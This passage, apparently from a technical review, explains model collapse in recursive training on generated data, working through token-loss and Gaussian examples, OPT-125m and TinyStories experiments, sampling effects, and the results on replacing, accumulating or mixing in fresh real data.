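Imagine a model that reads $N$ tokens and gives each token a probability equal to its share of them. It then draws $N$ tokens at random with these probabilities, and they become the training text for the next model. A token with probability $p$ is absent from all $N$ draws with probability

$$(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$. The token should turn up once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't turn up at all. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can produce it.

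A bigger dataset doesn't help by itself. When $p$ is small, the expression is close to $e^{-Np}$, which depends only on $Np$, the number of times the token is expected to occur. A phrase expected to occur once in a dataset of a trillion tokens also has a 37% chance of disappearing.

A token's expected share of the text stays the same despite this loss, because in the 63% of cases where the token survives, it occurs 1.58 times on average. But tokens keep dropping out and none return, so eventually only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each token's chance of being the last one equals its original share of the text.

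Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes. If a rare token occurs $c$ times in the original text, the chance that it is still there after $k$ rounds is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

The factor $g_k$ falls roughly as $2/k$, so a token that starts out ten times as common lasts about ten times as long.

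| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly certain | nearly certain | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues also tested their theory on models that count short sequences of words. They started from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and generated a million tokens per round. The predicted number of surviving tokens was close to the actual number.

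A neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, unlike a model that only counts how often tokens appear. It can also write a sentence it has never seen by combining patterns from similar ones. This should slow the loss of rare content, but some of what the network generates this way will be wrong.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The second example uses numbers instead of words. It starts with a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. Each round draws $M$ numbers from the latest curve and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the numbers most probable).

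The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Their own mean sits in the middle of the sample, so it is closer to them overall than the true mean is, and the estimate comes out too small. On average it is $(M-1)/M$ of the true variance, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover as a special case. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is therefore

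$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^t$$

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects the estimate on average. The expected variance then stays at 1, but the variance of an actual chain shrinks to zero. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that both statements hold with probability one for any fixed sample size.

To see how, suppose that each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the variance, and ten of each leave less than 6%. A few lucky chains with many factors of 1.5 grow enormous and keep the average at 1, while nearly all the others shrink. What matters for a single chain is the average logarithm of the factor, which is negative. For the corrected Gaussian it is

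$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\sigma^2_{t+1}}{\sigma^2_t}\right] \approx -\frac{1}{M-1}$$

With $M = 100$, a typical chain has a variance of about 0.36 after 100 rounds, although the average variance over all chains is still 1. Without the correction, a typical chain's variance falls to about 0.13. Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the variance close to zero grows at most in proportion to $M$.

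The mean also drifts by a random amount each round. With the corrected variance, its expected squared distance from the starting point after $t$ rounds is $t/M$. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, this equals the original variance.

Collapse can be avoided even here. Ott shows that the variance need not vanish if the number of samples per round, $M$, grows fast enough for the sum of $1/M$ over all rounds to be finite. If $M$ starts at 100 and doubles each round, the sum is 0.02, and a typical chain loses about 2% of its variance in total. Fresh real data can also prevent collapse, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that any fixed share of it is enough when earlier data are kept.

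### Three sources of error

In both examples, the only errors come from finite sampling. Shumailov and colleagues regard these as the main cause of collapse and identify two other causes.

One error is limited expressivity, where the model can't represent the data no matter how much of it is used in training. The one-peaked student with a two-peaked teacher, described earlier, has this problem. If the two peaks are at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them puts 25% of its samples between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the real data lie. If this were the only error, it would occur only once, because the next model would be trained on data from a single Gaussian, which it can fit exactly.

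The other is imperfect optimisation. Even with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent them, the algorithm or the loss it minimises may keep training from finding the right parameters.

These errors can offset or reinforce one another. A more flexible network can come closer to the real distribution, but it can also fit more of the noise in its training sample and pass that noise on to the next model.

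### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on WikiText-2. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block with 64 more. This produced a dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They continued through nine rounds of generated data and ran each version of the experiment five times.

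They measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

In the first version of the experiment, each later model trained for five passes on generated text alone. Shumailov and colleagues report that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the curves in the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper as rising, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which would be a perplexity of 38 to 51. By either account, the later models were worse than the first but still far better than OPT-125m without fine-tuning.

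In the second version, every round of training included a random 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. These models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the real data. People often cite the result as evidence that a little real data helps a lot, which may still be true.

Shumailov and colleagues scored the generated text with the first model. Later rounds contained more text to which this model assigned high probability, and also more that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval parish churches, the first model produced a muddled passage on Revival architecture. By the fifth round, the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth, it was about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

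Such repetition is common in small language models, so Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising it. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the penalty led the models to produce worse continuations instead of repetitive ones.

### How the choice of sampling method speeds up the loss

Shumailov and colleagues generated text from OPT-125m with beam search, rather than drawing tokens at random as the counting model does. Their beam search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returned the most probable one at the end. Unlikely wording therefore rarely appears in the output, even though the model gives it some probability.

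*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six ways of generating text over nine rounds of training. Beam search and always taking the most probable token caused the most severe collapse. Random sampling led to a slower, roughly steady decline. The OPT-125m results therefore probably overstate how fast a model would degrade if trained on ordinary samples.

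Few developers use completely unmodified sampling, though. A common setting is a temperature $\tau$ below 1, which changes the probabilities $p_i$ to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two phrasings. At a temperature of 0.7, the rarer phrasing appears 4.2% of the time. If the next model learns this distribution perfectly and is also sampled at 0.7, the share falls to 1.1%, and after another round to 0.16%. This loss comes from the low temperature rather than from finite sampling, so no amount of data prevents it.

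Truncated sampling removes the least likely tokens completely. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, while top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The effect compounds because it applies at every step. If the discarded tokens hold 2% of the probability each time, only $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of the 100-token texts the model would otherwise write are still possible.

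Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what a missing tail does to the next model. They assume that the item with frequency rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, as is roughly true of words. If truncation removes everything beyond rank $k$, a student that memorises $T$ generated examples has an error on real data of about

$$T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

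The first term shrinks as the student sees more generated data, but the second does not. Even without truncation, a generator trained on $T_0$ real examples has a cut-off at about $k = T_0^{1/\beta}$, because it has seen few of the rarer items.

With $\beta = 1.5$ and a million real examples, the cut-off is around rank 10,000. If we ignore constants, a student trained on a million generated examples has an error of 0.02. A thousand times as much generated data lowers the error only to 0.011, while the same amount of real data would lower it to 0.001. Repeating the process for $n$ rounds adds the second term $n$ times.

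Dohmatob and colleagues report matching results for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and for a small network that computes greatest common divisors. The small network trained on another network's answers failed to learn some divisors that the one trained on correct answers learned.

### Declining linguistic diversity

Perplexity doesn't directly measure how varied a model's writing is, but *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured this variety over six rounds with OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family. The tasks were summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. Every model started as a new copy of OPT-350M. The first was trained on human text, and each later one was trained only on the previous model's outputs.

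The table gives three of their measures as percentages. Word variety is the share of three-word sequences that are unique. Grammatical variety is the average difference between sentence structures, and variety of meaning is the average distance between numerical representations of the sentences' meanings.

| Task | Measure | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Words | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
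| News summaries | Grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Words | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Scientific abstracts | Grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Scientific abstracts | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Words | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories | Grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Word variety fell in every task, and much of the drop came before any model had trained on generated text. For stories, 26 of the 32 points were lost between human writing and the first model's output, so most of that drop reflects a small model's limits and how the researchers sampled from it.

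Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines most in creative tasks. The grammar scores for stories fit that conclusion, but between the first and sixth models, word variety fell by only 6 points in stories and by about 19 in the other two tasks. The sampling settings may explain this difference. For news summaries, the researchers used a top-$p$ of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, which is almost the same as always taking the most probable token. For stories, they used a top-$p$ of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7.

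Variety of meaning hardly changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that training on generated text affects form more than content. Another possible reason is that the models answered the same human-written prompts in every round. For example, a summary of an article about floods is likely to be about floods even if the model's vocabulary has narrowed.

One example in the paper shows how a common pattern can crowd out others. Human abstracts sometimes end with a link to the code or data. By the fifth round, a single generated abstract contained several links and repeatedly stated that the code was available.

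Guo and colleagues also tried adding fresh human stories in each round, one for every four generated ones, but this slowed the decline only slightly. When they instead discarded the 20% of generated stories that a grammar model rated least acceptable, the decline was much faster, presumably because the filter also removed unusual but good writing. Filtering can therefore improve the quality of each response while making the collection less varied, which is a risk in the selection methods that developers use in post-training.

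### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about whether some of these results are model collapse at all, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions in use:

- a severe increase in error on real data;
- any increase in error compared with training on real data;
- error that grows without limit over the rounds;
- variety that shrinks towards zero;
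- a change in how quickly error falls as the training data grow, as Dohmatob and colleagues found;
- the loss or blurring together of distinct kinds of data;
- the loss of rare real data;
- the appearance of content that the real data would not contain.

Shumailov defines early collapse as the loss of rare data. The table shows how five of the definitions apply to the Gaussian with the corrected variance and to OPT-125m trained without original data.

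| Definition | Gaussian | OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in error | Collapse | Collapse |
| Error grows without limit | Collapse on average, but not in a single chain | No collapse |
| Variety shrinks to zero | Collapse | Not reached in nine rounds |
| Rare real data disappear | Collapse | Disputed |
| Content foreign to the real data appears | Not applicable | Collapse |

The Gaussian's average error grows without limit because its mean drifts, not because its variance shrinks. The shrinking variance eventually stops the drift in any single chain, since the size of each step depends on the current variance. Ott proves that each chain's error settles at a finite value. The average over all chains still diverges because in rare chains the variance grows very large before it shrinks.

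*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single chain of models rather than by an average over thousands, because developers train only one chain. By that definition, the Gaussian still loses all its variety, but its error doesn't diverge.

Schaeffer and colleagues believe that OPT-125m did not lose rare data. They cite the plateau in perplexity and the finding that later models tended to write text to which the first model assigned a higher probability. But a model that is losing rare words and facts would also be expected to shift towards probable text, and average perplexity can level off while perplexity on rare passages gets worse. Testing this would require measuring the loss on rare passages of real text separately, which the reported average doesn't do.

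The same problem of interpretation arises with image models. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mix of data that included its own outputs. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because its error had stopped growing. Schaeffer co-wrote both that paper and the survey of definitions. Whether or not it counts as collapse, a doubling of error would matter a great deal to anyone using the model.

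Even a count of rare items can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image model on pictures of clothing, adding noise to some of its outputs before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the real bags more varied.

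Model collapse still has no agreed definition, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). This makes general statements about it hard to assess. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. In the counting model, it is irreversible only while no real text enters the chain, because a single new occurrence of a lost token would bring that token back.

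### How these experiments differ from the training of leading models

The most important difference is that these experiments mostly replace the old data, training each model only or almost only on its predecessor's outputs, whereas developers of leading models keep their old data and add to them. The early work on collapse assumed that all earlier data are replaced, which Schaeffer and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

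The experiments were also much smaller than commercial training runs. WikiText-2 has about two million tokens, and Shumailov and colleagues kept each generated dataset the same size. Meta pretrained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Commercial models also tend to be more capable than their predecessors, while the experiments used the same small model in every round. Shumailov and colleagues expected larger models trained from scratch to collapse too, but did not test this because of the energy it would use.

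The main experiments used all the generated text without checking it. Developers who add synthetic data on purpose usually select responses or rewrite real documents, though the story experiment suggests that selection can reduce variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that total collapse would take a very long time. In the counting model, the expected number of rounds until one token remains is proportional to the number of tokens per round. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse begin.

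That is reassuring about late collapse but not about early collapse. In the counting model, a phrase that occurs three times in a quadrillion tokens has only a 40% chance of surviving ten rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare content, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

Some of the differences make the experiments milder than real training. The researchers used human-written text as prompts in every round, which kept the subjects varied. They also started each round from a model pretrained on human text, so generated data had not affected its initial knowledge. A developer who pretrains a new model on a web full of generated pages does not have such a starting point.

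## Why keeping or adding real data changes the outcome

Most of the experiments that ended in collapse threw away the old data at every round. Keeping it makes a large difference, and so does adding new human text. Take a developer who starts with 1,000 real examples and has each model write another 1,000. By the tenth model, there are three common set-ups:

- Under replacement, the model trains on 1,000 examples, all from the ninth model.
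- Under accumulation, it trains on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are real.
- Under a fixed budget, it trains on a random 1,000 of those 10,000, so about 100 are real.

### Replacement and accumulation in linear regression

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where every step can be written out. The model predicts a number $y$ from $d$ inputs $x$ by giving each input a weight. The real data are $T$ examples of $y = x \cdot w^* + \epsilon$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\epsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting the model by least squares gives $\hat{w}_1 = w^* + e_1$, where the noise causes the error $e_1$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the expected squared error is

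$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

To make synthetic data, the developer takes the same inputs, lets the fitted model predict $y$ and adds new noise of the same variance.

When each model's outputs replace the earlier training data, each fit recovers the previous model's weights plus a new error with expected square $E_1$, so $\hat{w}_n = w^* + e_1 + \dots + e_n$. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error after $n$ fits is $nE_1$.

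Under accumulation, every batch has the same inputs, so the fit to all the data is the average of the fits to the separate batches. Batch $n$ alone would give $\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n$, and the earlier $n-1$ batches together give $\hat{w}_{n-1}$. Therefore

$$\hat{w}_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat{w}_{n-1} + (\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat{w}_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The new batch makes up only $1/n$ of the data, so its error shrinks by a factor of $n$ and its squared error by $n^2$. The total after $n$ rounds is

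$$E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

After ten rounds, the sum is $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 1.55$ under accumulation, compared with 10 under replacement. With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, $E_1$ is 0.1, so the tenth model's error is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore analysed a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but the latest model generates all of it. The error then grows like the sum of $1/i$, slowly but without limit. The table gives errors as multiples of $E_1$. Its last row covers a developer who collects new real values of $y$ instead of generating them.

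| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's outputs, constant amount | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest model's outputs, growing amount | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Real data only, growing amount | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

So keeping the old data matters more than having a lot of data. But models trained on the accumulated data never get back down to the first model's error. In this example, a developer with ten batches would get a lower error by deleting the nine synthetic ones.

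The factor $\pi^2/6$ isn't special to regression. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), Dey and Donoho extended it to a large class of standard distributions, as long as the number of rounds is fixed and the samples are large. For the one-dimensional Gaussian, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the exact limits under accumulation. With $M$ samples per round and an original variance of 1, the expected variance and the expected squared error of the mean approach

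$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{M})}{\pi/\sqrt{M}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{M})}{\pi/\sqrt{M}} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{6M}$$

For $M = 100$, the variance settles at 98.4% of the original and the squared error of the mean settles at 0.016. With replacement, that squared error reaches 1 after 100 rounds.

### The same comparison with language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated these stories, so the "real" data were themselves synthetic, but they came from outside the loop. In each round, a new model made one pass over its training data and then generated a dataset as large as TinyStories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories from the original dataset.

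| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, latest outputs, growing amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | Not tested |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | Not tested |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

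By round 10, replacement had raised the loss of the first model in the table to 2.91, which means its perplexity rose from 6 to 18.

The loss fell under accumulation, which the regression theory doesn't predict. Extra training probably explains much of this, since one pass over four datasets takes four times as many steps as one pass over the first. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the original text alone gave a loss of 1.99, much lower than the 2.28 from one pass over four rounds of accumulated data. The gain therefore isn't evidence that the generated stories taught the models anything new.

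Sampling at a low temperature of 0.3 removes unusual wording, and under replacement this ruined the models within a few rounds. Under accumulation it did almost no harm, presumably because the original stories still contained the unusual wording. However, the original stories were still a quarter of the data in round 4, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after fifty rounds.

Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model. When this model was trained on photographs of faces, its error kept rising slowly, and the faces it generated no longer had glasses or accessories. It could still reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, so it had not entirely lost the ability to represent them. In another group's experiment, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention but can't explain, an image model got worse quickly despite accumulation. Each round of that experiment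 added twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing dataset.

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with much larger language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, which served as the real data. Over ten rounds, the loss on held-out HelpSteer2 examples rose under replacement but not under accumulation.

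### A fixed training budget

Under accumulation, the tenth model needs ten times as much computation as the first, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a version that keeps computation the same for each model. In all five settings they tried, including fine-tuning Gemma 2 and pretraining on TinyStories, the error was higher than under accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

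Estimating the mean of a Gaussian shows why it levels off. The random draw gives each model an extra error, and the model passes this on to the batch it writes. Each new batch therefore brings in almost twice as much error as under accumulation, but it is still only $1/i$ of the pool in round $i$. If the samples are large enough for the variance to stay close to 1, the squared error as a multiple of the first model's is

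$$\underbrace{1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}\left(2 - \frac{1}{i-1}\right)}_{\text{error in the pool}} \;+\; \underbrace{1 - \frac{1}{n}}_{\text{error from the draw}}$$

This is 2.65 after ten rounds and never exceeds 2.94. By round 1,000, a draw of 1,000 examples contains about one real example, but the error is still bounded because the real data kept the first few models accurate, and those models' outputs are still in the pool.

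An average error can hide the loss of rare content under a fixed budget too. Zhang and colleagues address this by forecasting how likely a rare type of image is to fall below a chosen share within a given number of rounds. In their setup, each model trains on a fixed number of fresh real images and a fixed number of its predecessor's outputs.

When the budget is limited, it helps to know whether the number of real examples or their share of the data has more effect. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of HelpSteer2 examples and outputs from a model already trained on HelpSteer2. Both factors mattered, but the number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in loss, while their share alone explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic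 ones almost always raised it, and removing them sometimes lowered it more than doubling the real data did.

The HelpSteer2 experiment is evidence against using synthetic data in fine-tuning only in a narrow case. The synthetic responses came from a model trained on the same dataset, nobody selected the good ones, and the test measured how well the final model predicted HelpSteer2's responses. Developers who distil from a stronger teacher or keep only correct solutions add information that this experiment left out.

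### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, who also studied missing tails, reached a much more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). They found that one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

They too used linear regression, but with only one round. A share $p$ of the training examples comes from a synthetic source whose weights are $w^* + \delta$ instead of $w^*$. The expected squared error of this source is $c^2$, so a small $c^2$ means good synthetic data. If the dataset grows without limit while $p$ stays the same, the noise averages out and the fit approaches a weighted average of the two sources:

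$$(1-p)\,w^* + p\,(w^* + \delta) = w^* + p\,\delta$$

The error therefore can't fall below $p^2c^2$, however much data the developer collects. With real data alone, it would fall towards zero.

How much this matters depends on $p$. If half the data are synthetic, the floor is a quarter of $c^2$. If one example in a thousand is synthetic, the floor is a millionth of $c^2$, which few developers would notice. With real data alone, the error is about $\sigma^2 d/n$ for $n$ examples. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, it takes a million real examples per input to bring the error down to that floor, compared with a hundred for the floor at 10% synthetic data. The formula gives a floor for any synthetic share above zero, so one in a thousand is an example rather than a threshold. An earlier version, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), used one in a hundred.

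Giving the synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. Dohmatob and colleagues found that mixing in real data over several rounds can remove it, but only if the real data grow at least as fast as the synthetic data. They also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more. Their theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. They report that experiments with GPT-2 models trained on children's stories agree with the theory.

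### Bounded error and continued improvement

These results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error stays below some limit as the rounds go on. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows, as it would with real data. Under accumulation, an error that settles at 1.64 times its starting value stays below a limit but does not keep falling as the dataset grows.

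The two formulas give similar numbers. A generator fitted to $T$ real examples has a squared error of $E_1$, so $c^2 = E_1$. If a developer adds more and more of the generator's outputs, $p$ approaches 1 and the floor approaches $E_1$. With accumulation, the error ends somewhat higher, at $1.64E_1$, because the later models add their own errors.

The source of the generator's error does differ between the two models. In the accumulation model, the error comes only from having too little real data, so a developer who starts with 100 times as much real data gets a limit about 100 times lower. Dohmatob and colleagues instead hold $c^2$ fixed as the dataset grows, which is more realistic if the generator differs from human writers for reasons that more data wouldn't fix, such as sampling at a low temperature or training to write like an assistant.

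### Conditions for accumulation to work

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked how generally accumulation keeps the error bounded. They studied maximum likelihood, which is the principle behind the usual language-model loss, with $n$ real examples at the start and $n$ synthetic ones added in each round. They proved that the error stays small under these conditions:

- The true distribution belongs to the family that the model can represent, and parameters close to the true ones are allowed too.
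- Different parameters give different distributions, and every distribution in the family can produce the same outputs.
- The log-probability of an output changes smoothly with the parameters. Near the true parameters, its second and third derivatives are bounded and very large gradients are rare.
- Near the true parameters, any small change to them noticeably changes the distribution. In technical terms, the Fisher information matrix has no eigenvalues close to zero.

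Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the parameters after $T$ rounds satisfy

$$\lVert \theta^{(T)} - \theta^* \rVert \le C \sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is now the number of parameters and $C$ depends on how smooth the family is. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound. It only affects how large $n$ has to be, and $n$ needs to grow no faster than a power of $\log T$. The real share of the data can therefore shrink to almost nothing.

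Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every token some probability, so it can produce the same texts whatever its parameters are. The first and last conditions look more doubtful. No finite network represents human writing exactly, and large networks usually have many parameters that could change without much effect on the output.

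Accumulation can fail even when the model learns well from real data. In one constructed example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, partly in a spike that gets extremely narrow as its share of the probability grows. The first model is almost perfect, but it puts a tiny probability, around $1/(4n)$, between 2 and 3. About one time in five, at least one of its $n$ outputs falls there. Fitting the second model can then place the spike on that output, because the gain in likelihood outweighs the worse fit to the real data. In another example, collapse eventually happens for every sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as $\log\log n$.

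Both examples are artificial and depend on a tiny parameter change causing a huge change in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that accumulation could fail this way in a smooth family. Still, the examples show that keeping the real data does not always prevent collapse.

A more ordinary failure can occur when an analyst uses the accumulated data to choose the variables for a regression. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the error is bounded only if this selection keeps the variables that matter. If synthetic data cause the analyst to drop one of them, the later fit can't correct for the omission.

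### Adding new real data

So far, the only real data have been those from the start. People also keep writing, so each new crawl of the web contains some fresh human text mixed with model outputs. Turgeman and Tirer worked out what this does to a Gaussian when the developer keeps everything and can't tell the two kinds of data apart. Let $s_t$ be the share of real data in the batch added in round $t$, $b_t$ the size of that batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it. The fitted Gaussian converges to the true one if and only if

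$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} s_t\, \frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the pool that is fresh real data from that round. If all batches are the same size, $b_t/N_{t+1}$ falls roughly as $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so any constant real share of each batch is enough, even 1%. That share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. If it falls as $1/\ln(t+2)$, it is 14% in round 1,000 and the model still converges. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, it is 3% by then and the model settles on a wrong answer.

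This is a statement about infinitely many rounds, and convergence can be extremely slow. With a constant real share $s$, new data pull the mean back by about $s/t$ of its remaining error in round $t$. Over many rounds this leaves about $t^{-s}$ of the original error, or $t^{-2s}$ after squaring. Sampling noise adds a squared error of order $1/t$, and whichever of the two falls more slowly determines the result:

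$$\text{squared error} \;\sim\; \begin{cases} 1/N & s > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ (\ln N)/N & s = \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1/N^{2s} & s < \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

When most of the new data are real, synthetic data make the error larger by a constant factor but don't slow its decline. When most are synthetic, the amount of data needed to reduce the error rises quickly as the real share falls. To halve the squared error, the developer needs 4 times as much data if a quarter of it is real, 32 times as much if a tenth is real, and about $10^{15}$ times as much if 1% is real. In one set of simulations with 10% real data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall.

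The same calculation shows when detecting synthetic data is useful. If synthetic examples are a minority, removing them all has limited benefit. But with a million examples, of which only 5% to 10% were real, Turgeman and Tirer found that perfect detection helped about as much as having a thousand times more data.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on small photographs, and most of the results matched the theory. With 25% synthetic images in each batch, image quality improved about as fast as with real images alone, but stayed slightly worse. With only synthetic images added, quality never exceeded the first model's, but any decline was bounded. When synthetic images made up a large share, however, improvement eventually stopped even though new real images were still being added, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their training method or model was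 too simple, but a lasting mismatch of the kind Dohmatob and colleagues describe would have the same effect.

### How much human data a biased generator needs

The Gaussian theory assumes that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, allow for a sampling temperature $\tau$ and for small training errors. Their model learns the probabilities of $n$ possible outputs, and each round adds $r$ human examples for every synthetic one. Write $\theta$ for the learned probabilities, $h$ for the human ones and $S_\tau(\theta)$ for the learned probabilities after the temperature has changed them. Apart from training errors, the learned probabilities settle where

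$$S_\tau(\theta) - \theta + r\,(h - \theta) = 0$$

We can apply this equation to the earlier example, in which people use one phrasing 90% of the time and another 10%, and the model samples at a temperature of 0.7. Without human data, the rarer phrasing fell to 0.16% in three rounds of replacement. It settles at about 6% with one human example for each synthetic one, and at about 1.2% with one human example for every nine synthetic ones. Human data keep the rarer phrasing from disappearing but don't restore it to 10%.

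Marchi and colleagues asked how large $r$ must be to guarantee that the model stays close to this balance. An earlier analysis had measured closeness by Euclidean distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outputs. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of $n$ outputs and another over the other half, they have no outputs in common, yet the Euclidean distance between them is only $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.002 for a million outputs. A model can therefore stay within a small Euclidean distance of the right distribution without sharing any outputs with it.

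They used the Fisher–Rao distance instead, which compares distributions $p$ and $q$ by

$$d(p, q) = \arccos\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}\right)$$

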